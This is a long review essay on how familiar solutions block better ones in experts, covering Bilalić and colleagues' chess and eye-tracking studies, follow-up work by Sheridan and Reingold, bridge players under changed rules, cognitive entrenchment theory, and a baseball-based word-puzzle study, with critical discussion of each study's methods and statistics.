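Saariluoma wanted to study what he called apperception, roughly how a player makes sense of a position. In *Chess and content-oriented psychology of thinking* (2001), he argues that players recognise a pattern of pieces together with the moves that belong to it, such as the smothered mate. Like a schema, the pattern then guides which moves they consider, so they look at ten to a hundred moves where a computer would generate millions.

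Bilalić and colleagues thought his experiments were poorly suited to testing whether experts are rigid, because only three of his players were rated above 2100, he told players to hurry, and he did not give those who failed a one-solution problem. The missing problem matters less in the further experiment, where the second group's success shows that players at that level could find the better moves, though not that the particular players who missed them could have done so.

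Two players did not fit the pattern. One master avoided the trap the first time, and a Grandmaster saw both alternatives. Bilalić and colleagues wanted to know whether this was luck or whether the strongest players are harder to trap.

### One position, two mates

The researchers left out the practice problems because skilled players already know the smothered mate. They recruited players from clubs in Oxford, Tuzla and Sarajevo and at a Bosnian team championship. The 34 stronger players saw the two-solution problem on a laptop and thought aloud while being recorded on tape. They had unlimited time and were asked to find the shortest way to win.

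Players who missed the mate in three then got the one-solution problem. It looks almost identical, but a black bishop now guards a square that the knight needs for the smothered mate, so only the mate in three still works. Another 24 players, ranging from average to good amateurs, saw only this version.

| Group | Mean Elo rating | Players | Found the mate in three, two-solution problem | Found it, one-solution problem |
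|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 6 | 100% | not shown |
| International Masters | 2443 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 2129 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | 8 | not shown | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | 8 | not shown | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | 8 | not shown | 0% |

All 34 stronger players, including the Grandmasters, noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of finding the shorter mate were between three and four times worse for a player rated 100 points lower. The players who missed it all found it in the one-solution problem, so they were capable of finding it.

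Anyone who saw the mate in three would have known that it was shorter than a mate in five, so the players' judgment hardly came into play. (Other strong players, who had seen both mates, greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues would find the short one.)

### Five more positions

The smothered mate is unusually memorable, which might have exaggerated the effect. The two mates also begin with the same move, so players had to spot the alternative in a position they could only imagine. In a second experiment, Bilalić and colleagues used five problems in which the familiar and better solutions began with different moves. They took three of the problems from Saariluoma. In one, White can check with a knight and then trade it for a rook, which is a clear gain, but sacrificing the queen forces mate in three.

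The participants were 36 new experts: 12 International Masters and Grandmasters, 12 Masters and 12 Candidate Masters. They had five minutes per problem and were asked for the best move, which is closer to what players look for in a real game. On the first four problems, the top group found the better solution 92% of the time, the Masters 69% and the Candidate Masters 35%. Again, everyone who missed a solution found it in the one-solution version.

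The same problem can trap an average player but not a Candidate Master. All 36 experts solved the fifth problem, which was easier, but fewer than half of the average players (Class C) found its better solution while the familiar one was available. All of the Class C players found it once the familiar one was gone.

The scores in this experiment show less clearly than those in the first whether a player thought of the solution. A player who thought of the queen sacrifice but wrongly rejected it would get the same result as one who never thought of it.

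### Where "three standard deviations" comes from

Bilalić and colleagues measured the size of the effect by asking how much weaker a player would have to be to do equally badly without the distraction. They say chess ratings have a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of 200 points, so a rating of 2500 is five standard deviations above average.

The researchers matched stronger players' scores on the two-solution problem, where the familiar solution could distract them, with similar scores from weaker players on the one-solution problem, where it could not. International Masters, at five standard deviations above average, found the mate in three 50% of the time on the two-solution problem. The closest match was Class A players, at two standard deviations above average, who scored 63% on the one-solution problem. The two groups differ in skill by three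 standard deviations, or about 600 rating points. The other groups follow the same pattern.

| Stronger group, two-solution problem | Weaker group, one-solution problem | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters (with Grandmasters in the second experiment) | Class A | 50% and 63% | 92% and 91% |
| Masters | Class B | 18% and 13% | 69% and 66% |
| Candidate Masters | Class C | 0% and 0% | 35% and 47% |

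This effect is very large. In their 2010 review, Bilalić and colleagues put the chance of losing to a player three standard deviations weaker at close to zero.

The estimate is rougher than the rows suggest. In the first experiment, the 50% success rate comes from three of six International Masters, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88%. The match between the Candidate Masters and Class C players adds almost no information, because two groups that both score zero may still differ greatly in ability. The groups are also about one standard deviation apart, so the method can barely distinguish an effect of three standard deviations from one of two and a half.

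The second experiment gives better support, since it used four problems and no group scored zero. But the same 24 weaker players provided the one-solution scores in both experiments, so the second is not a fully independent check. The size of the effect must also depend on the problem, since the familiar solution did not measurably impair the experts on the easy fifth problem. The figure of about three standard deviations describes how these positions affected these players, and there is no reason to expect it in other positions, let alone in medicine or engineering.

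### First memory, then a short search

Bilalić and colleagues considered three possible explanations for why only some players found the better solution. Stronger players might see it first, notice it while double-checking the familiar one, or search for longer.

In the first experiment, nobody saw the short mate first. Grandmasters found it after a median of 7 seconds of further searching, and the successful International Masters and Masters after 9 and 10 seconds. Those who failed gave up after 8 or 9 seconds. In the second experiment, the times were longer but again similar for successful and unsuccessful players. Successful Candidate Masters, for example, took a median of 20 seconds and unsuccessful ones 22.

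The researchers therefore proposed a two-stage account. First, the position reminds the player of a solution, usually the one she has met most often. She then searches briefly for something better. This search also relies on memory, since she has little time to calculate and mostly considers moves that the position suggests. Stronger players have an advantage in both stages because they know more patterns and can tell similar positions apart by small details.

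The second experiment shows both advantages. Excluding one problem in which nobody saw the better solution at once, the top group saw the better solution immediately in two-thirds of cases, the Masters in one-third and the Candidate Masters in about one-ninth. The first stage also fits a 2022 study by Medvegy and colleagues, cited by Raab, in which skilled players thought of only a few moves and often picked the first.

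The search times are weaker evidence than they look. Bilalić and colleagues take them to rule out persistence as the reason some players succeeded. But a player who finds the mate after 7 seconds stops because she has found it, and she might have been willing to search for another minute. Her search time can't be compared directly with the time after which another player gave up.

Those who failed also stopped early. Masters took 44 seconds on average to find the short mate in the one-solution problem, and Candidate Masters took 120. On the two-solution problem, both groups gave up looking for a shorter win after a median of 8 seconds. These times aren't quite comparable, because the 8 seconds started only after the player had spotted the smothered mate. Still, someone who needs a minute or two to find a mate is unlikely to find it in 8 seconds. Some players may have missed the shorter mate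 because they stopped too soon, rather than because the familiar idea kept it from coming to mind.

The familiar solution would still be the cause, since it gave the players a reason to stop, but the remedy would be different. Players who stopped too soon need only more time and a reason to keep looking, but even much more time might not help if their attention is stuck.

A later comparison suggests that stopping early only partly explains the effect. Bilalić and colleagues report in the 2010 review that experts who started with the one-solution problem solved it in 37 seconds. Comparable players who had first tried the two-solution problem took 78 seconds, even though they had already studied an almost identical position. The smothered mate apparently kept distracting them after it no longer worked.

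### Are stronger players less rigid?

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that greater expertise makes players more flexible. The results support this in one sense, because a Grandmaster is less likely than a Candidate Master to miss a better solution when given the same position with the same tempting one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge simply makes experts increasingly rigid.

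It is less clear that a familiar solution has a weaker hold on stronger players. They may just be better at finding chess moves of every kind, including moves that a familiar idea makes hard to see. They could then find the better move more often even if the familiar idea hindered them as much as it hinders weaker players.

The researchers' estimate points towards this reading. International Masters, Masters and Candidate Masters each performed like players three standard deviations below their own level. If the familiar solution lowers every group's performance by about the same amount, then stronger players succeed more often because they start from a higher level. The Grandmasters in the first experiment might be an exception, but there were only six of them. They also never saw the one-solution problem, so the experiment doesn't show how easy the mate would have been for them without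 the distraction.

Comparing each group's scores on the two versions is not enough to establish whether the Einstellung effect weakens with skill, because the short mate was an easier problem for stronger players. The familiar solution seems to have lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points among International Masters, 82 among Masters and 100 among Candidate Masters. But every expert who tried the one-solution problem solved it, so only the solving times show how hard each group found it. International Masters needed 23 seconds, about half as long as Masters and a fifth as long as Candidate Masters.

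A fairer test, which neither experiment ran, would match the problems to each group's skill, so that all groups found them equally hard when no familiar solution was available. The researchers could then add a familiar solution and see whether the stronger groups' performance fell less.

Bilalić and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, namely that the better solutions in the second experiment were more familiar to the strongest players, who therefore had nothing to overcome. They reply that stronger players also did better when the better solution did not come to mind at once. In those cases, the top group found it 11 times out of 12, compared with 13 out of 24 for the Masters and 11 out of 32 for the Candidate Masters. To reduce differences in familiarity, they also ran a third experiment with specialists in a single line of play, and the highest-rated players again did best.

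This reply shows that stronger players do more than recognise the answer immediately. It does not separate resistance to a familiar idea from general skill at searching, since a stronger player should also search better when there is nothing to resist. Bilalić and colleagues may not see this as a problem, because they regard knowledge as the source of flexibility and write that the way to avoid inflexibility is "not less expertise but more". On that view, being flexible means having skill to spare. The advice is sensible for a chess player who wants to miss fewer good moves, but it does not show that an expert working at the limit of her ability is less prone to the effect than a weaker player at the limit of his.

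The experiments also do not show what happens among weaker players. The researchers gave the first two-solution problem to some players below Candidate Master level, and all of them failed. They take this as evidence that success does not fall and then rise as skill increases. But none of the average players could find the short mate even when it was the only one available, so this problem could not test whether knowing less had made them more open-minded.

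### A later test with mixed results

Sheridan and Reingold tested the same idea in 2013 with new positions. In one problem, a familiar-looking attack on the king was a good move, but there was a better one elsewhere on the board. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the familiar move, so the experts were no better at avoiding it.

The tie is weaker evidence against Bilalić and colleagues than it first appears. The other nine experts all chose one of the best moves, whereas a novice may pass over the familiar move because she doesn't see its appeal, and then play something worse. Across all four problems in the study, the experts' moves were clearly better. The tie also comes from a single problem with small groups, and Sheridan and Reingold had no one-solution version to show who could have found the best move without the distraction. In interviews afterwards, two of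 the eight experts who had chosen the familiar move still had not ruled out that it led to checkmate, which it didn't. Those two had miscalculated, so the mistake was partly a failure to check the move properly.

In Sheridan and Reingold's other three problems, the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts played it, and most of the novices avoided it too. This suggests that people abandon a familiar idea more easily when it plainly fails. But in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, all three groups of experts did worst on a problem whose familiar move led to a forced loss. Even in the top group, a quarter of the players missed the right move. The loss may have been harder to foresee than in Sheridan and Reingold's positions. If so, players abandon a bad familiar move only when they can see that it is bad.

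In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2014), Bilalić and McLeod say both teams' results suggest that more expertise makes people more immune to cognitive bias, "whether chess, science or medicine", though neither team tested scientists or doctors. They add that even Grandmasters failed when the researchers made the position tricky enough, which fits the idea that the strongest players have the same weakness as everyone else but show it only on harder problems.

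## What chess players' eyes show about the mechanism

Players who missed the mate in three said they had looked for something shorter than the smothered mate. Their accounts could not show whether they had stopped looking too soon or had kept thinking about the smothered mate without realising it. To find out, Bilalić and colleagues tracked players' eye movements in a study published in 2008 as *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*.

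An eye tracker records where on a screen a person looks, and for how long. The researchers picked out three squares that matter only to the smothered mate and four that matter only to the mate in three. They calculated what share of the time each player spent looking at each set. Because some players took longer than others, the researchers analysed the first ten seconds and the last five seconds before the answer separately, and divided the time in between into four equal parts.

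The participants were two new groups of Candidate Masters, one given the two-solution problem and the other the one-solution problem. As before, nobody in the first group found the mate in three and everybody in the second did. The groups were small, with five players tracked on the two-solution problem, according to Scientific American.

The players with the two-solution problem said they had searched for a shorter mate after spotting the smothered one. But they kept looking at the squares of the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. The players with the one-solution problem at first looked about equally at squares that belonged to the solution and squares that did not. Shortly before announcing the answer, they began to concentrate on the right ones.

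Strong players usually find the relevant part of the board quickly. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment by Charness and colleagues that compared experts (average rating 2238) with intermediate players (average rating 1786). The experts looked more at the pieces that mattered to the best move, and the difference appeared within the first five fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot).

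Bilalić and colleagues attribute the first group's failure to the schema that the familiar position activates. The schema directs the player's attention to features relevant to the smothered mate, so most of what she notices confirms that it is the right answer. She still believes she is searching with an open mind.

The researchers later told the players that the short mate had also been possible on the first board. One player insisted that the problem must have been a different one, saying, "I would have noticed such a simple solution." This time a player was judging a claim about a better solution, and he wrongly rejected it. But he doubted whether the two boards were alike, not whether the mate worked, and a second look at the first board could have settled that.

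These players then needed 78 seconds for the one-solution problem, while players who came to it fresh needed 37. Lingering distraction may not be the only reason. They had just convinced themselves that no shorter mate existed and may have been slow to look for one again. Averages from such small groups are also unstable, and Candidate Masters in the earlier experiment had needed 120 seconds.

In Scientific American, Bilalić and McLeod give the same figure, 37 seconds, for the average time the five players took to declare the smothered mate the fastest win. If both figures are right, the players who failed spent about as long on the board as fresh players needed to solve the one-solution version. This would make it less likely that they stopped too soon, although they spent some of that time finding the smothered mate. The matching figures could also be a mistake in the article.

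### How precise is the measurement?

Three of the four squares that belong to the shorter mate touch a square that belongs to the smothered mate. A good player can probably see a neighbouring square without moving her eyes. Sheridan and Reingold cite several studies in which experts picked up chess patterns at the edge of their vision. Bilalić and McLeod's statement that people "literally do not see" the details they need is therefore stronger than the eye movements justify.

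A few of the squares assigned to one mate also matter in the other. In the smothered mate, the knight passes through the square to which the queen moves in the shorter mate. A player thinking about the knight's route might look at this square, and the researchers would count that as time spent on the shorter mate, making the player seem less stuck than they were. In a variation of the shorter mate, the black king can retreat to one of the smothered-mate squares, and looking at that square would make a player seem more stuck than they were.

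### A better move elsewhere on the board

Sheridan and Reingold's experiment largely avoids these problems because the best move was always in a different part of the board from the familiar one. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices 12 problems, eight of which were there only to disguise the study's purpose. In the other four, White seemed to have a well-known checkmate in one corner of the board, but Black's pieces could prevent it. One position resembled the smothered mate, except that a bishop guarded the square the knight needed. Players had up to three minutes to choose White's best move.

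Experts and novices both looked at the corner almost immediately, and most said afterwards that they had considered the familiar move first. Over the four problems, the two groups spent nearly the same share of their time looking at the corner, but the experts looked more often and more briefly.

| Looking at the corner with the familiar move | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first look | 0.4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
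| Share of looking time | 62% | 63% |
| Number of separate looks | 27 | 18 |
| Average length of a look | 2.4 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

In the first of the four problems, the familiar move was good but not the best. The eight experts and eight novices who chose it kept looking at the corner until the end, while the nine experts who chose one of the best moves gradually looked away from the corner. Bilalić and colleagues had compared players on two slightly different boards, but here the successful and unsuccessful players saw the same position, so a difference between boards can't explain the result.

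Sheridan and Reingold sorted the players by the move they chose, which weakens the comparison. Players who have settled on a move will probably look at it while checking it, and players who have found a better one will look at that instead. Some of the difference in where the players looked would therefore appear even if the familiar move had never kept anyone from finding a better one.

Sheridan and Reingold also warn that the share of looking time is ambiguous. A player may keep looking at the corner because she cannot let go of the familiar move, or because she has found a better move elsewhere and is working out how it will affect the pieces in the corner. One successful expert, for example, wanted to bring a distant knight into the attack there.

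To help tell these apart, Sheridan and Reingold counted separate looks, each lasting from the moment the eyes entered the corner until they left it. The successful experts made more separate looks than the players who chose the familiar move, and the gap widened over time. This fits the idea that these experts were going back and forth between their new move and the pieces it would affect. The count is still indirect evidence, since any player who divides her attention between two areas will make more separate looks at each. The researchers' interpretation is plausible because of the players' own comments.

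They suggest that looking time alone may make players seem more stuck than they are. This is less of a problem for the 2008 study than it might seem. None of the players given the two-solution problem found the mate in three, so they could not have been looking at the other squares to plan it.

### When the familiar move fails

In the three problems where the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from the corner. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder provides feedback, because a player who follows it a little further and sees that it loses a piece knows she needs another move, while a good but second-best move gives no such warning. They add that the smothered mate in the 2008 study may have made players feel they had already solved the problem, and so less motivated to continue.

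On this account, motivation and attention work together, because a player who believes she has an adequate answer has less reason to move her eyes elsewhere.

In interviews about the first problem, the nine successful experts said they had ruled out a checkmate in the corner and then looked elsewhere. Of the 16 players who chose the familiar move, six had not ruled out checkmate. The other ten thought the move would improve White's position, so its failure to force checkmate was apparently not enough to make them reject it.

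The experiment does not prove that the blunders caused the difference between the two conditions. Sheridan and Reingold used different positions for each condition, and the familiar move was good in only one position, which always came first. Players may therefore have become warier of apparent checkmates by the time they met the blunders. A cleaner test would use a single position and turn the familiar move from good to a blunder by moving one piece.

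### Do players miss the move because of where they look?

In the 2008 study, the researchers controlled whether the smothered mate was available, so it is reasonable to conclude that its availability caused both the failure to find the shorter mate and the difference in eye movements. But they did not control where the players looked. A player who cannot stop thinking about the smothered mate will look at its squares, so her gaze may be a result of that preoccupation rather than the reason she missed the shorter mate.

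*Eye Movements in Risky Choice* points out that researchers can settle such questions only by manipulating eye movements. It describes an experiment in which Shimojo and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive. Making people turn their eyes to one face more often shifted preferences towards it by about 10%. Showing them one face for longer without a shift of gaze had no such effect. Neither chess team tried the equivalent, which would be to draw players' eyes to the squares of the better solution, perhaps by making those squares flash, and see whether more players found it.

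Biased looking can also accompany a biased decision without explaining it. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, 75 people learned from feedback that was partly immediate and partly delayed. They gave too little weight to the delayed part and tended to look longer at the immediate part. But people who looked more at the immediate feedback did not show more biased learning.

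If chess players' eyes only follow their thoughts, much of Bilalić and colleagues' account could still be right. The eye movements would show that players were still thinking about the familiar idea while they believed they were looking for another, but not that looking at the wrong squares kept them from thinking of the better one.

### Familiar words in anagrams

Ellis and Reingold looked for the same mechanism in reading words, a skill most adults have. Sixty students saw three letters in the middle of a screen and three more around them. They had to form a five-letter word from the middle letters and two of the outer ones. In half the problems, the middle letters spelled a word, such as HUT when the answer was TOUCH. In the other half, the letters were in a meaningless order, such as UTH.

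Students were slower when the middle letters formed a familiar word. The word slowed them to an average of 15.3 seconds to find the answer, compared with 13.4 seconds when the middle letters did not form a word. They also solved slightly fewer problems with a word in the middle (52% against 54%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

When the middle letters formed a word, the students' individual looks at them were shorter, and their looks at the outer letters were longer. The chess researchers' account might instead lead one to expect the word to hold their gaze. Ellis and Reingold suggest that a word is easy to remember, which frees the eyes to look elsewhere, but hard to break up to fit new letters into it. They add that the word may have captured the students' thinking in a way that eye movements could not reveal.

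This may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a fixed gaze counts as evidence that a familiar idea has captured someone's attention, but a wandering gaze doesn't count against it, eye movements alone cannot prove the theory wrong. Researchers would need to say in advance when they expect the eyes to stay on what is familiar.

Ellis and Reingold's experiment is also a loose test of the chess result. All the letters of the word in the middle belonged in the answer, so the word was not a first solution competing with a better one. They also compared looks at the middle and outer letters only in problems that the students solved, whereas the chess players who kept looking at the familiar move were those who failed. Ninomiya and colleagues' jar experiment is a closer parallel, because the students who never noticed the shortcut had almost stopped looking at the jars it required.

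### From chess to confirmation bias

In the 2010 review, Bilalić and colleagues hypothesize that the same mechanism underlies many other errors, and they hope future research will test this. Their main example is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Four years later, in Scientific American, Bilalić and McLeod went further and called the Einstellung effect "the basis for many cognitive biases". The new eye-tracking evidence they described was Sheridan and Reingold's, which also came from chess. Sheridan and Reingold leave open whether errors in other fields, such as radiologists missing abnormalities, have the same cause.

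*Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2022) found that people seek out information that supports what they already believe. A chess player who keeps examining the smothered mate while supposedly looking for something else is doing much the same. But her behaviour may have a different cause, since she wants to find a shorter mate and has no belief to defend.

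Biased gaze explains other examples less well. The review mentions that when people try to recall as many American states as they can, they remember fewer if they are first given some of the names. They have to retrieve the remaining names from memory, so where they look cannot explain why they miss them. One can say that the examples capture attention in memory, but "attention" then covers almost any case in which one idea crowds out another.

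Bilalić and McLeod also discuss the nineteenth-century neurologist Paul Broca, using Stephen Jay Gould's account. Broca found that French brains were smaller on average than German ones and attributed the difference to body size, but he did not make the same correction when he found that women's brains were smaller than men's. In the first case he saw the awkward evidence and explained it away, whereas the chess players hardly looked at the squares they needed to see to correct their mistake. His failure to consider body size in the second case is more like theirs, although he had a conclusion he preferred and they did not.

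A bias towards a favoured option can also arise without any difference in attention. *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain* uses a model in which people accumulate evidence until they have enough to choose. People might choose a favoured option because evidence for it builds up faster, or because it has a head start and needs less evidence. Earlier studies had linked eye movements to how fast evidence builds up, but in this study a head start explained people's choices better, which made an explanation based on attention less likely.

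The difference matters for experts who judge other people's solutions. Bilalić and colleagues cite research by Lord, Ross and Lepper in which people accepted weaker evidence for their own views than for opposing ones. An expert who does this applies a stricter criterion to unfamiliar solutions, whereas one who never looks at the details that make such a solution correct has a sensitivity problem. Tracking experts' eyes while they assess someone else's solution could help distinguish these problems, but the chess studies tracked only players who were choosing their own moves.

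## Bridge players under changed rules

In a study published in 1989, the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge so that some of what good players knew became wrong, and compared how experts and novices coped. In the chess experiments, by contrast, the rules stayed the same and the familiar solution often still worked.

Four people play bridge in two partnerships, with 13 cards each, as Pagat's *Contract Bridge* explains. They begin by bidding, which lets partners tell each other in code about the suits and strength of their cards. Then one player leads a card, the others add a card of the same suit if they can, and the highest card usually wins the trick. The winner leads to the next trick.

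Much of the skill lies in keeping or regaining the lead. A player who holds the ace of hearts and several high diamonds can win a trick with the ace, then lead her diamonds one after another and hope to win with each.

Frensch and Sternberg had participants play against a computer. Some of the changes affected only the surface of the game, such as the names or order of the suits. Deeper changes altered who led the next trick. For example, if the lead went to whoever had played the lowest card, the player with the ace of hearts would win her trick but have to let someone else choose the next suit, so her plan would fail even though every card had kept its value.

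Pretz, Naples and Sternberg summarise the results in a chapter on how people recognise and define problems. The experts played much better than the novices after a surface change. A deep change harmed the experts' play more than the novices', though only "in the short run". Bilalić and colleagues add that the novices had more trouble with changes to how the game looked, and that the experts still outplayed them in the modified game.

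Pretz and colleagues describe the deep change as a change to the rule about who leads, while *Expertise as mental set* describes it as a change in the bidding procedure. Sternberg co-wrote the Pretz chapter and helped run the experiment, so its description is probably more reliable. The chapter does not report how large the drops were or how many hands the experts needed to recover. It therefore supports a claim about which group's performance dropped more, but not about how much rigidity harms performance.

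### Losing more and still playing better

Each group's loss is measured against its own play under the normal rules, so the experts could lose more than the novices and still play better than them. If, to use invented numbers, the experts' score fell from 80 points to 60 after the change and the novices' fell from 40 to 35, the experts would have lost 20 points and the novices only 5, but the experts would still be 25 points ahead.

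A larger loss is also weak evidence that old habits get in the way, because knowledge can stop helping without doing any harm. Pretz and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment in which Chase and Simon asked chess players to reconstruct positions from memory. Experts did better than novices when the pieces stood as they would in the middle of a game, but no better or worse when the pieces stood at random. The experts' performance dropped more because it had been better to begin with.

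The same could be true of bridge. The rule change can't disrupt a novice's plan for regaining the lead if the novice never makes one.

Frensch and Sternberg concluded that the experts' entrenched strategies interfered with their play. A good test of this would compare the experts with equally able people who had no bridge habits, such as strong players of other card games who learned the altered version from scratch. If these newcomers beat the bridge experts, the old habits would be the likely cause. The experts' victory over the novices does not rule out interference, because one habit may have held the experts back even though they still won by keeping better track of the cards.

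The new rule may also have been harder to play by, regardless of what a player was used to. Research on puzzles offers a way around this problem. Pretz and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Kotovsky and colleagues that used a puzzle about three circus acrobats who jump between flagpoles and stand on one another's shoulders. In one version, a bigger acrobat could not stand on a smaller one. The other version reversed this rule, so the biggest acrobat had to go on top.

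The two versions have the same logical structure, so a solution to one can be translated into a solution to the other. People still took significantly longer when the large acrobats stood on the small ones, presumably because of what they already believed about acrobats. A comparable bridge experiment would need two groups who had grown up with opposite rules about the lead and then switched to each other's rule.

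### Why a deep change might hurt experts more

Experts tend to organise what they know around underlying principles. In a 1981 study, also described by Pretz and colleagues, physics students sorted problems into groups. Undergraduates grouped problems that involved similar objects, such as something spinning or falling, while graduate students grouped problems that needed the same physical principle. If bridge experts likewise think in terms of who controls the lead, a new rule about the lead should bother them a lot and new names for the suits only a little.

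This contrast is probably too simple, because bridge experts also depend on how the cards look. *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Memory Advantages in Bridge Experts* (2025) reports a memory experiment with 52 experts, who had each trained for more than 10,000 hours, and 55 people who knew playing cards but not bridge. Both groups saw hands of 13 cards in four columns, sometimes with one suit per column and sometimes with the suits mixed.

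The experts' advantage in remembering the cards depended on the grouping by suit, but not detectably on whether the cards within a column ran from high to low. In a second experiment, the familiar look of a hand affected how well the experts recognised it, and both its look and their abstract knowledge of the rules affected how well they recalled it. A change to the surface of the game may therefore hinder experts too, although an expert may remember the cards less well and still know how to play them.

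Another explanation is that practice makes responses automatic. Bilalić and colleagues describe Logan's 1988 theory, in which a beginner works out each answer with a slow general method and stores it in memory. As she gains experience, she increasingly remembers the answer before she can work it out, which makes her fast. But if the rules change, her memories are still of the old game, and one of them may supply an answer before she has worked out what the new rule requires.

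On this account, experts should do worst when they play quickly. They should also recover as they build memories of the new game, which fits the short-lived loss that Pretz and colleagues report.

Unlike the chess players who missed the shorter mate, a bridge player who plans as if the old rule applied soon sees her plan fail, because the lead goes to a player she did not expect. Seeing the failure gives her a better chance to correct herself.

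### Cognitive entrenchment

In a 1996 passage quoted by Bilalić and colleagues, Sternberg drew the broader lesson that experts can become so entrenched in a way of doing things that "it becomes hard to see things differently". In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), Dane developed this idea into a theory of cognitive entrenchment, which he defined as high stability in a person's schemas for a field.

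The theory of cognitive entrenchment starts from the idea that an expert's schemas tend to be larger than a novice's and to contain more connections, which helps the expert decide quickly (Law Department Management Blog, *Cognitive entrenchment, a term that describes the rigidity that may encrust expertise*). The same connections could make change harder. In bridge, the rule about the lead affects how much an ace is worth, which suit to play first and when to hold back a high card. An expert who learns a new rule has to revise all of these judgments, while a novice has few to revise.

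Dane's theory is meant to explain why experts may struggle to solve unusual problems, adapt to new conditions and come up with new ideas. The claim about new ideas goes back at least to 1962, when Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science quoted by Bilalić and colleagues, wrote that the people behind fundamental inventions had almost always been very young or very new to their field.

Kuhn's observation cannot show that a newcomer has a better chance of succeeding than an expert, because it starts from people who succeeded and leaves out the many newcomers who achieved nothing. Pretz and colleagues cite contrary evidence from work on creativity, which suggests that people need considerable expertise before they can recognise and pose valuable new problems.

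Dane argues that experts need not become rigid, because entrenchment also depends on their work environment and where they direct their attention. An expert whose conditions keep changing has to keep revising what she knows, and one who pays attention to matters outside her field has other ideas to draw on. Two equally skilled bridge players could differ in flexibility if one had played the same bidding system with the same partner for twenty years and the other had often changed systems and partners.

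This is plausible, but some variety may not be enough. Bilalić and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Schneider and Fisk, who found that responses can become automatic even when the practice material is only mostly consistent. If that also applies to complex skills, an occasional odd case would do little to keep an expert flexible. The conditions might have to change often enough that no single response usually works.

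The theory is also hard to test, because researchers cannot observe the stability of a schema directly. If they call an expert entrenched because she failed to adapt, entrenchment cannot also explain the failure. They would need to measure stability beforehand, perhaps by asking experts on several occasions how ideas in their field relate. They could then test whether the experts with the most stable answers adapted worst to a new rule.

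Comparing experts in stable and changing jobs would not be enough either, because flexible people may choose jobs that change. A stronger test would randomly assign beginners to learn a game under constant or varying rules, train both groups to the same standard, and then introduce a rule new to everyone.

Writers disagree about how much evidence there is that experts adapt badly. Trinh (2019), in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, says research has shown that experts adapt to change more slowly than novices do. In 2008, Bilalić and colleagues called the evidence that experts are either flexible or inflexible "sparse and unconvincing".

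### Is bridge with new rules still bridge?

According to Bilalić and colleagues, a game with changed rules is a new game in which nobody is an expert yet, though it may resemble the old one. The bridge players' difficulties would then show that it is hard to move from one field to a related one, but would not show whether experts are rigid in their own field.

The objection is strongest against using the experiment to predict how experts will handle unusual cases in normal practice. A bridge expert who meets a strange hand under the usual rules can still rely on everything she knows, but some of that knowledge is false under the changed rules.

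That argument is less convincing as a reason to set the experiment aside. The experts still outplayed the novices, so much of their skill must have carried over, and they remained experts in the relative sense. Bilalić and colleagues also define flexibility as the ability to adapt to problems that require new methods or changes to existing ones, and a new rule about the lead creates this kind of problem. If every change that makes an old method fail also creates a new field, experts can never turn out to be inflexible in this way.

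Whether a change creates a new field is probably a matter of degree. Renaming the suits hardly makes bridge a new game, but reversing the value of every card might. It would be more useful to ask how much of an expert's knowledge remains true after a change, and how much of the rest now leads her to make bad choices.

### Rules that change at work

*Expertise as mental set* describes a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues in which expert accountants and novices read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The experts were less likely to apply the new information correctly.

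This result reflects more poorly on the experts than the bridge result, because they did worse than the novices instead of only losing part of their lead. The "new game" objection is also weaker here, since tax law with one more exception is still tax law, and clients expect their accountants to keep up with it. The experts may have had reasons for hesitating, perhaps because they thought another provision still allowed the deduction. But if the new rule was as clear as the novices' answers suggest, knowing the usual treatment seems to have hurt the experts' performance.

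The accountants had also just read the exception, so they did not have to discover it, whereas the bridge players had to find good plays under a new rule and the chess players had to find a better mate. The accountants' task was closer to that of an expert judging whether an unfamiliar solution is right. Marchant and colleagues' results suggest that experts can stick to the familiar answer even when given the missing information, although applying a rule to a case differs from assessing someone else's work.

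Chess960 is another way to test how well skill survives a change in a game. It shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces but leaves the rules of chess otherwise much the same. Memorised openings become mostly useless, but knowledge of tactics should still help. The change therefore removes an advantage without making much of a player's knowledge misleading. If rule changes hurt bridge experts more only because they had more to lose, strong chess players should lose part of their lead in Chess960 but seldom do worse than weaker ones. Comparing the same players' results in both games, with equal time to think, would show how much of their lead depends on familiar openings.

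*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that a neural network with an Elo rating of 2750 in standard chess drops "closer to amateur level" in Chess960. The network chooses moves without searching ahead, so its drop is a poor guide to how a grandmaster would do.

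## Baseball knowledge, word puzzles and whether expertise increases rigidity

When the rules of a game or a tax code change, some of what an expert knows becomes false. Knowledge that is still true can also mislead an expert by bringing the wrong idea to mind. The psychologist Jennifer Wiley tested this with baseball fans and word puzzles.

She adapted the remote associates task, which Mednick introduced in 1962 to study creative thinking. The solver sees three words and has to find a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each. For *blue*, *knife* and *cottage*, the answer is *cheese*.

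A puzzle meant to mislead baseball fans can start with *plate*, from the baseball term *home plate*. The second word, *broken*, also goes with *home*. If the third word is *rest*, the fan's first idea, *home*, is right (rest home). If the third word is *shot*, *home* no longer works, and the answer is *glass* (plate glass, broken glass, shot glass).

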